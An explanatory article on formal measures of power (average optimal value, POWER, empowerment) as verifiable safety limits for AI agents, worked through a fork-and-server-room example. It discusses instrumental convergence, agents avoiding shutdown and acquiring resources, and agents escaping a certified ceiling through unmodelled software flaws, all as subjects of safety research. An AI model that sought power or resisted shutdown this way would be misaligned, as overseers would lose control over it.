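# Formal measures of power as safety specifications for AI agents: average optimal value, attainable utility and empowerment

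## Background: agents, environments and what a verifier checks

Formal measures of power quantify how much an agent could bring about from its current situation. An agent is any system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a program that moves through a simulated grid, a robot, or a language model that operates a computer. Researchers have proposed several such measures, including the average value the agent could obtain over many possible goals, the change that a single action makes to what the agent could achieve, and empowerment, which expresses in bits how far the agent's actions determine what happens later. Much of the interest in these measures comes from AI safety. If a measure tracks power, a developer might prove that its value stays below a limit and offer the proof as evidence that an AI agent does not seek power.

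### Common means to many ends

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to the word's ordinary meaning. Money is a form of power because it helps with most goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because restraint hinders most goals. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power, even if the agent does not like power or wish to dominate anyone.

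The worry is that AI systems might seek power as a means to their other goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it would score any action that lets this happen very low. It would also benefit from more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

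Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this pattern the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something an agent has reason to pursue for what it leads to. The thesis holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that they raise the chance of success for very many final goals in very many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarizes this as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. The clearest example is staying in operation, since an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running. Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to pursue convergent values. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, provided that checking had no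 downside for it.

Bostrom cautioned that acquiring resources may not benefit an agent that lacks cheap technology or competes with others of similar strength. He also cautioned that a convergent reason does not make particular actions predictable, since the agent may find means that no human has thought of. Other researchers doubt the premise and suspect that the concern projects human motives onto machines. Turner and colleagues, partly in answer to that doubt, proved theorems about when optimal behaviour tends towards power. They made no claim about when large real systems might behave this way.

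Unforeseen means are also a good reason to place a requirement on power itself. A developer can forbid an agent to copy itself or disable its off switch, but such a list covers only the acts that somebody thought of. A limit on a quantity that rises with any gain in options would, if it worked, cover the others as well. Testing leaves a similar gap because evaluations can prove the presence of problems but not their absence, as *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. A proof covers every case that falls under its assumptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly includes formal verification, along with methods for building systems guaranteed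 to meet their specifications.

### Markov decision processes and optimal value

To put a number on what an agent could achieve, one needs a model of the agent's surroundings. The standard choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities:

$T(s' \mid s, a)$ = the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

These probabilities, as known or assumed by whoever does the calculation, make up the dynamics model. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action and not on the path by which the agent arrived. A policy is a rule for behaviour:

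$\pi(a \mid s)$ = the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

Goals enter through a reward function $R(s)$, which assigns a number to every state. Most calculations give later rewards less weight. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards along the way, and the optimal value is the largest such sum that any policy can obtain:

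$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

In practice one rarely compares whole policies. The optimal value of a state equals its own reward plus the discounted optimal value of wherever the best action leads,

$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*_R(s'),$$

so a computer can work backwards from the states whose values it already has.

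Optimal value describes the best an agent could do, so $V^*_R(s)$ stays the same even if the agent follows a poor policy and collects less reward. Turner and colleagues interpret it as the agent's ability to achieve the goal $R$ from state $s$. If each reward function represents one goal, then optimal values for many reward functions describe an ability to achieve many goals, which was the informal meaning of power.

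### The fork example

A small environment makes these definitions concrete. An agent stands at a fork, where it can wait, go to Off, enter an Office or enter a Server room. Off is permanent. The Office leads to two permanent outcomes and the Server room to four, and in either room the agent must pick one on its next move. Moves are deterministic, so the chosen action always leads to the intended state.

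| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Fork | Fork (by waiting), Off, Office, Server room |
| Office | O1, O2 |
| Server room | S1, S2, S3, S4 |
| Off, O1, O2, S1, S2, S3, S4 | The same state, for ever |

This makes ten states, seven of which are permanent outcomes. The agent can wait at the fork indefinitely, but the fork is not a permanent outcome because the agent can also leave.

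Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each step in S3 and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal value from S3 is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The Server room is one step away, so its optimal value is 9, and the fork's is 8.1. The optimal value is 0 from the Office, Off and every other permanent outcome, because no policy can reach S3 from there.

The example also illustrates instrumental convergence. Suppose each of seven goals rewards a different permanent outcome and nothing else. The best first move is the Server room for four of them, the Office for two, and Off for one. Six of the seven goals therefore give the agent a reason to avoid Off, although none of them rewards survival itself. This count weights all seven goals equally, which needs to be justified.

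### What a verifier does

Formal verification, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes it, first models a system and its requirements mathematically and then determines by algorithm whether the two are compatible. For a neural network the requirement usually has two parts. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair: a condition $\Phi$ that marks out a region of inputs, and a condition $\Psi$ on the network's output. The verifier has to settle whether

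$$\text{for every input } x \text{ that satisfies } \Phi, \quad \Psi(N(x)) \text{ holds},$$

where $N$ is the network. The most common case is local robustness, in which the inputs are all the slightly altered versions of one image and the output condition demands the same label for each.

Such a region contains too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a toy example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes $z = y_1 + y_2$. Since $z = 2x_1$, it never exceeds 2. Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, gives an upper bound of 4, because it adds the maximum of 2 for $y_1$ to the maximum of 2 for $y_2$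 without accounting for the connection between them.

That 4 is a sound upper bound, a number provably at least as large as the true quantity. It proves the requirement $z \le 5$, but it is too loose to prove $z \le 3$, so the method returns "unknown" for that requirement even though it holds. Tighter methods keep track of how $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the inputs and arrive at exactly 2. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller pieces and computing new bounds for each until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verifying robustness is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, and complete verifiers need exponential time in the worst case.

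An annual competition gives some idea of what verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,618 problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the two transformers in the image-robustness benchmark had fewer than 80,000 each. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained nothing for "unknown" and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The large penalty makes sense because a verifier that sometimes certifies false claims is of little use. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs if a result is very close to the specified limit, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round.

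### From outputs to outcomes

Suppose the agent at the fork is a neural network that receives a camera image and returns a score for each of four moves, and the agent makes the move with the highest score. A verifier could prove that "Server room" does not get the highest score for any image in some region around a picture of the fork. In the current environment, this means that the agent avoids the more powerful position when it sees those images. But the proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it doesn't depend on what lies behind either door. If someone rebuilt the environment so that the Office led to four outcomes and the Server room to two, without changing the view from the fork, the same proof would still be valid, but it would show that the agent avoids the room with fewer options.

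Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while safety requirements often concern relations between inputs and outcomes. Verifying claims about behaviour over time requires treating the agent and its environment together, as a closed loop in which each action changes the next input. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop checks such as local robustness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) formally defines a closed-loop system with eleven components. One is the network, and the others include the initial states, the equations of motion, a time horizon, a goal set and the unsafe states at each step. Similarly, a benchmark in the 2026 competition for certifying that a controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable includes a second network that approximates the drone's dynamics.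 Any resulting proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

A power measure requires more than a closed loop. An agent that waits at the fork forever never reaches an unsafe state, and a closed-loop verifier could prove this, even though the Server room is one move away. A check of the agent's actual path would miss that possibility, but optimal value accounts for it because it takes the maximum over every policy, including policies this agent will never follow.

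### What a numerical specification needs

A requirement on power would take the form "this quantity is at most $c$", applied to an agent's situation or to its actions. A proof of such a statement certifies something about safety only if five conditions hold.

1. A defined quantity. There has to be a formula that yields one number once its inputs are fixed. "The agent has little power" does not qualify. "The optimal value for this reward function, from this state, at this discount rate" does.

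2. Known inputs. Every measure of power needs a dynamics model or a set of goals, and some need both. If the model is wrong, the proof concerns a different environment. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this: if the model errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one chance in a thousand of error per step and a thousand steps, that leaves about 37 per cent.

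3. A threshold. Someone has to choose $c$, and zero will seldom do, because an agent that can accomplish nothing is of no use. At the fork, a limit that only Off satisfies would rule out all work along with all danger. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle its risk criteria by collective deliberation, which puts the choice outside mathematics.

4. A sound upper bound. The verifier must produce a number $U$ that is provably no smaller than the true quantity, and then show that $U \le c$. An estimate from samples will not serve, however accurate it usually is, because it may fall below the true value. A bound that is sound but loose fails in a different way, since it leaves the verdict at "unknown" for agents that in fact comply.

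5. A reason why staying under the threshold means safety. No verifier supplies this, because it concerns the link between the formula and the harm that people want to prevent. A related difficulty already affects work on language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation of natural-language requirements into formal ones tends to get the syntax right and the meaning wrong, so that a proof built on the translation risks false assurance. With power the gap can open even when the formula is exactly what its designer intended. If O1 happens to be a catastrophe, an agent in the Office has only two options and can still choose it.

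## Power as average optimal value

Optimal value is defined for one goal at a time. Turner and colleagues turn it into a measure of power, which they call POWER, by averaging it over a distribution of goals and then making two corrections.

### What a state makes available

The construction starts from where a policy takes the agent. The state visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ lists, for every state, how many visits the agent can expect to make, with later visits discounted:

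$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. In the fork example at $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that goes from the Server room to S3 makes one visit to the Server room and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ discounted visits to S3. Every visit distribution adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

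$\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of visit distributions available from $s$. Off has one, the Office has two and the Server room has four. The fork has eight, because the agent can end in any of the seven permanent outcomes or wait forever. Turner and colleagues include only policies that always take the same action in the same state, which excludes plans such as waiting three times and then entering the Office. Excluding such plans doesn't affect optimal value, because for every reward function at least one of the included policies is optimal.

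The value of a policy is the number of discounted visits to each state times that state's reward, summed over all states. Optimal value is the largest such sum:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \; \sum_{x} R(x)\, f_x(\gamma),$$

where $f_x(\gamma)$ is the entry for state $x$ in the visit distribution $\mathbf{f}$.

This form separates the agent's options from its goal. The dynamics model determines $\mathcal{F}(s)$, and the goal enters only through $R$.

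### Averaging over goals

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a goal distribution whose rewards stay within fixed limits. The average optimal value of a state is

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\!\left[\max_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \; \sum_{x} R(x)\, f_x(\gamma)\right].$$

This definition takes the maximum over policies before averaging over goals, so the agent may use a different policy for each goal. Averaging first would measure how well the best single policy does on average across all goals, and would leave out the value of choosing a policy to suit each goal.

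To calculate it for the fork example, let the reward of each state be an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. An agent in the Server room picks the best of four outcomes, so the calculation needs the expected maximum of four draws. The chance that $n$ draws all fall below $v$ is $v^n$, and the mean of their maximum works out as

$$\int_0^1 v \cdot n v^{n-1} \, dv = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The expected maximum is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the Server room has an average optimal value of $0.5 + 9 \times 0.8 = 7.7$, where 0.5 is the expected reward of the room itself. The average is 6.5 for the Office and 5 for Off.

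### Two corrections

This average has two faults as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which no action can change. With independent uniform draws, this extra term is 1/2 in every state and does not affect the ranking, but with other goal distributions it can. For example, if every goal assigns a reward of 1 to the Office itself and 0 to the Server room, while all other rewards remain uniform, then at $\gamma = 0.5$ the average optimal value is about 1.67 in the Office and 0.8 in the Server room, although the Server room offers twice as many outcomes. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes this effect.

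The average also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the total number of discounted visits does. Between $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the figure for the Server room rises from 7.7 to 79.7 with no change in what the agent can do there, and no fixed threshold could suit both. Once the present visit is gone, the remaining visits add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the inverse makes them add up to 1, which gives the definition:

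$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

POWER is the weighted average reward per step, starting from the next step, that an agent would collect if it pursued each goal perfectly.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.0 | 50.0 | 1/2 |
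| Office | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 |
| Server room | 7.7 | 79.7 | 4/5 |

The discount rate does not affect POWER at these three states because the agent's next step takes it to the state where it will remain. It matters at the fork because the agent may have to pass through a room with a poor reward to reach a good outcome. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next state's reward counts, and with four next states to choose from, the agent has POWER close to 4/5. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the room's reward stops mattering, the agent gets the best of eight long-run options, and POWER tends to 8/9.

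For discount rates in between, one can treat each branch separately, because the four first moves lead to separate states with independent rewards. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in such cases one can multiply the probabilities that each branch's best value falls below a given number. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives the fork a POWER of about 0.86. Where the branches can't be separated this way, one can estimate POWER by averaging over sampled goals. Turner also proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average over 1,000 samples is within 0.05 of the true POWER with a probability of at least 98 per cent, but the estimate is not a sound upper bound.

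All these figures depend on the goal distribution. If it consisted of a single goal that rewards only Off, Off would have a POWER of 1 and the Server room a POWER of 0.

### Power-seeking as a comparison

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking relative to an alternative. In state $s$, action $a$ seeks more POWER than action $a'$ if it leads on average to states with at least as much:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a \sim T(s,a)}\!\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s_{a'} \sim T(s,a')}\!\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right].$$

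At the fork with $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting seeks the most POWER (0.86), followed by entering the Server room (0.80), entering the Office (0.67) and going to Off (0.50). Waiting ranks highest because it keeps every option open. An agent that never moves therefore counts as the most power-seeking at the fork.

Turner proves that at $\gamma = 1$, wherever an agent can stay put, staying put seeks at least as much POWER as any other action, because the agent can already reach any long-run outcome it could reach after moving. This makes waiting a poor baseline for a safety requirement at $\gamma = 1$. The rule "never seek more POWER than waiting would" would permit every action, so proving that an agent complies would establish nothing about it.

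A lower discount rate leaves room for gains. Suppose a corridor forces the agent to walk ten steps before it reaches the Server room. Turner's formula for such delays gives the start of the corridor a POWER of

$$(1-\gamma^{10}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma^{10} \cdot \tfrac{4}{5},$$

which is about 0.60 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.77 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Walking down the corridor raises POWER to 0.80 in both cases, but the rise is much smaller for the more patient agent because distant options already counted for nearly their full worth. The discount rate thus decides how much of a gain shows up at all, and whoever writes the specification has to choose it.

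The comparison also applies to only one state at a time. A policy may take the most POWER-seeking action in one state and the least POWER-seeking action in the next, much as people earn money to spend it. Turner concludes that power-seeking is not a binary property of policies, and many pairs of policies cannot be ranked by how power-seeking they are.

An optimal agent also does not always move toward more POWER. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, with uniformly distributed rewards and $\gamma = 1$, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. This can happen because POWER averages how much value an agent can get, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best. A certificate about POWER therefore covers only an agent's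 capacity, and claims about its likely behaviour need a separate argument.

### Proved properties

POWER is Lipschitz continuous in $\gamma$, so a change of $\delta$ in the discount rate changes POWER by at most $L\delta$ for some constant $L$. This holds from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 1$, so POWER has definite values at both ends, whereas empowerment in one of the same authors' examples does not converge as the horizon lengthens. If one action strictly seeks more POWER than another at $\gamma = 1$, it also does so at every discount rate close enough to 1. The proof shows that $L$ exists but does not give its size, so a verifier with a bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ would need further calculation to get one at 0.995.

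POWER also has a ceiling, the expected reward of the best state anywhere in the environment:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \le \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\!\left[\max_{s'} R(s')\right].$$

An agent has the maximum POWER if it can reach every state in a single step with certainty and remain in any of them. In the fork example, which has ten states, this maximum is 10/11, or about 0.91. Turner shows that POWER cannot fall below the mean reward when rewards are independent draws from one distribution, so every state in the example has POWER between 0.5 and 0.91. If the discount rate is strictly between 0 and 1 and the reward distribution is continuous, only a state that offers no choice has the minimum POWER.

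The narrow range of POWER makes thresholds hard to set. Under uniform rewards, a room with 100 permanent outcomes has a POWER of about 0.990, and one with 200 has about 0.995. A verifier would need bounds accurate to a few thousandths to tell these rooms apart, and a threshold of 0.8 would exclude any room with more than four permanent outcomes.

Counting states gives a tighter ceiling. Let $n_t$ be the number of states that the agent could occupy after exactly $t$ steps. At best the agent occupies the most rewarding of them at every step, so Turner obtains for independent uniform rewards

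$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \le (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \frac{n_t}{n_t+1}.$$

From the fork, the agent can be in four states after one step and in any of the ten after two or more. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $0.1 \times 4/5 + 0.9 \times 10/11$, or about 0.90, compared with a true value of 0.86. For the Server room the bound is exact. The bound is never below the true value, and computing it requires neither an optimal policy nor a sample of goals, but it does require a dynamics model to count the reachable states.

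A further result concerns reversible moves. Suppose all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, and two states $s$ and $s'$ can each reach the other in one step with certainty. Then

$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\right| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

An agent in the weaker state can move to the stronger one in one step. It loses at most that step's reward, which has weight $1-\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two states therefore differ in power by at most 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

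This is reassuring for ordinary movement, since a robot that crosses a room and can walk back has hardly changed its POWER. But the same bound applies to acquisitions. Suppose an agent can pick up a master key in one step and put it down in the next. At $\gamma = 0.99$, picking up the key changes POWER by no more than 0.01, however many doors it opens, because the agent was already only one step away from having it. A limit on the rise in POWER per action would therefore let the agent take the key, whereas a limit on the level of POWER would already have flagged the agent when the key came within reach. Turner proves that at $\gamma = 1$, all states have the same POWER if every state can reach every other with positive probability.

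### When the agent does not know the best policy

Optimal value assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues themselves object that some policy has the reader of their paper buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Similarly, every account's password is some sequence of keystrokes, so in a model whose actions are keystrokes, an agent with a keyboard has a policy that logs in to every account.

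They make the objection precise with an environment that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly not find the actions that lead to outcomes 3 and 4 in any reasonable time.

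The suboptimal version of POWER replaces the best policy with the best policy that the agent knows. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy that this agent would follow. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 the definition is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[(1-\gamma)\, V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right],$$

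where the average runs over goals $R$ from $\mathcal{D}$, over the action that pol prescribes in $s$, and over the next state $s'$. At the ends of the range one takes the limit. In their example Turner and colleagues follow one agent at the starting state through three stages of learning, with $\gamma = 1$ and independent rewards. The figures below take those rewards as uniform.

| What the agent knows | Policy it follows | Suboptimal POWER at the start |
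|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the environment | Random actions, whatever the goal | 1/2 |
| How to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | Goes to the best of three | 3/4 |
| Everything | Goes to the best of five | 5/6 |

The agent gains power in this sense without leaving the starting state or changing anything around it. Ordinary POWER stays at 5/6 because it already assumes complete knowledge, so it cannot measure what an agent gains by learning.

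Partial knowledge can even reverse which option offers more power. Ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left, with two available outcomes, and 3/4 on the right, with three. For the agent at the middle stage, the value is still 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, because outcome 5 is the only one it knows how to reach there. Going left therefore leads to more power that this agent can use, even though ordinary POWER is higher on the right.

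The theorems about which actions agents tend to take also assume optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes this assumption by extending the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their parameters.

### A ceiling for agents of any ability

The objection is much weaker when the aim is an upper bound. Fix a reward function $R$ and let $\pi$ be whatever policy pol returns for it. The value of $\pi$ in $s$ equals the reward of $s$ plus $\gamma$ times its expected value one step later. Rearranging this, and using the fact that no policy exceeds optimal value, gives

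$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[V_R^{\pi}(s',\gamma)\right] = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right) \le \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right).$$

The inequality holds for every goal, so it survives averaging over the goal distribution:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \le \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \quad \text{for every function pol}.$$

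A verifier rarely knows how capable an agent is. Tests may miss some of the agent's abilities, and further training may improve it after the verifier has issued a certificate. With a proof that POWER is at most $c$, the verifier doesn't need to know the agent's capability, because the same limit applies to the agent at every stage of its learning and to any more capable agent in its place. The proof does not involve the agent's neural network. Memory doesn't help the agent exceed the limit either, since by a standard theorem that Turner cites, policies that use the whole history attain no higher discounted optimal value than policies that use only the present state.

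The ceiling is guaranteed only if the dynamics model is accurate and both sides of the comparison use the same goal distribution. An agent that discovers an action missing from the model, such as exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that confines it, can exceed the ceiling without contradicting the proof.

The upper bound may also be too high to be useful. If the model includes every possible keystroke, the agent counts as able to enter any password, and a verifier would have to reject harmless programs as well as dangerous ones. Removing lucky guesses from the model would lower the bound, but it would again require an assumption about what the agent cannot find.

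Finally, the guarantee covers levels of POWER but not comparisons between them. In the environment with the two hidden actions, a proof that going left seeks less POWER than going right would be correct, yet an agent that has not found those actions gains more by going left.

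## Which goals count: how the average depends on the goal distribution

POWER is an average over goals, so it is undefined until someone chooses a goal distribution. The figures of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 for Off, the Office and the Server room come from choosing independent uniform rewards. Other distributions give different figures, and some reverse the order of the three.

| Goal distribution | Off | Office | Server room |
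|---|---|---|---|
| Every state gets an independent uniform reward | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| A fair coin gives every state a reward of 1 or 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 15/16 |
| One of the seven permanent outcomes earns 1, all equally likely | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| The same, but Off has probability 1/2 and the other six share the rest | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Only Off earns a reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same dynamics model. When only one outcome earns the reward and the six outcomes other than Off are equally likely to be the rewarded one, Off has more POWER than the Server room if its own probability of being rewarded exceeds 40 per cent. Turner and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their own example, so they needed another sense in which being shut down means having less power.

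### Counting permutations

Their solution compares a goal distribution with rearranged versions of itself. A permutation swaps which states get which rewards, and the orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions that permutations can produce from it. State $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for "most" distributions if, for every bounded distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s) > \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s')\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s) < \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s')\},$$

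where $\mathcal{D}'$ runs over the orbit of $\mathcal{D}$ and # counts its members.

The distribution that rewards only Off has an orbit of ten members, because the single reward can land on any of the ten states. The Server room has more POWER than Off in four of them (S1 to S4), Off has more in one, and the two tie at zero in the other five. The definition of "most" guarantees only that the Server room has at least as much POWER as Off in at least half of any orbit, so it can have strictly more in fewer than half, as it does here.

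If all rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the goal distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has a single member, so the inequality must hold for that goal distribution itself. This is why the first two rows of the table rank the three places by their number of options.

### What the theorems require

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues gives a condition under which one state has more POWER than another in this sense. It compares the visit distributions available from each state, ignoring those that are not strictly best for any reward function. The stronger state's set must contain a copy of the weaker state's remaining set, made by swapping pairs of states. In the fork example, swapping the Office with the Server room, O1 with S1 and O2 with S2 turns everything the agent can do from the Office into something it can do from the Server room.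 The Server room therefore has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. Because S3 and S4 are left over, the reverse is false for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

The condition is too strict to cover the Server room and Off, although the Server room plainly offers more. An agent in Off stays there forever, while an agent in the Server room must spend one step there before it settles, so no relabelling makes the two patterns match. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that the proposition needs as hard to satisfy.

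At $\gamma = 1$ the requirement is looser, because only the long-run share of time in each state matters. Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximise average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any state with the remaining outcomes worth considering, then for most distributions ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one. At the fork there are eight long-run options, including waiting for ever. For any reward function that gives all ten states different rewards, the best option is Off in exactly one eighth of the permutations, an Office outcome in a quarter and a Server room outcome in half.

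These results have several limits as a basis for a specification. Small irregularities can break the symmetry. If every choice in the Server room carried a 1 per cent chance of landing in Off, the Server room's long-run outcomes would all be mixtures while the Office's would still be pure, so the theorem would no longer apply to the two rooms. Theorem 6.13 concerns only where agents end up, so an agent that tends not to stay in a given spot may still pass through it. The comparisons hold pair by pair, and the permutations that favour the Office over Off need not be the ones that favour the Server room over the Office. Above all, the definition of "most" weights every permutation equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be far more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

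### Agents that someone can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, replaces optimality with a property of the decision-making procedure. The procedure has a parameter, such as a utility function, and chooses between a set of outcomes $A$ and a set $B$. It is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ with multiplicity $n$ if $n$ permutations each turn any parameter that leads to $A$ into one that leads to $B$, and all the resulting parameters are different. Then at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit lead to $B$ as to $A$.

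In their example, a Pac-Man player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. The same holds for procedures far from optimal, such as one that learns the rewards by trial and error, but not for one that always picks the same outcome or one too weak to reach the alternatives. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to its reward could redirect it to the other rooms.

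The result also depends on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards are attached to actions, at least four times as many permutations lead the player to choose another action as to choose the ladder, so it tends to die. If rewards are attached to the final screen, it tends to survive, because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one.

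Turner and Tadepalli also warn against a common reading of the earlier theorems. They acknowledge using "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals, and cite Turner's later argument that it often does not. In training, reward adjusts the network's parameters, and nothing ensures that the finished agent tries to maximise reward in new situations. So a statement about most reward functions concerns inputs to training, and they label the further step to the agent's internal goals as speculation. They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern or do not apply, including an AI aligned with human interests and one that nobody can retarget.

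This warning affects predictions more than it affects POWER as a measure of capacity. A verifier can use reward functions as a set of tasks for testing what an agent could bring about, even if no training process would instil them, but it still has to decide which tasks to include.

### Eight lamp colours

A small change to the fork example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose the agent also sets a lamp to one of eight colours when it picks O1 or O2. The Office now leads to 16 permanent outcomes instead of two. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER rises from 2/3 to 16/17 (about 0.94), above the Server room's 4/5. One-step empowerment, which in a deterministic environment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, rises from 1 bit to 4 bits if the sensors register colour, compared with 2 bits for the Server room. By both measures, the Office now gives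 the agent more power than the Server room, although the agent has gained only control over a lamp's colour.

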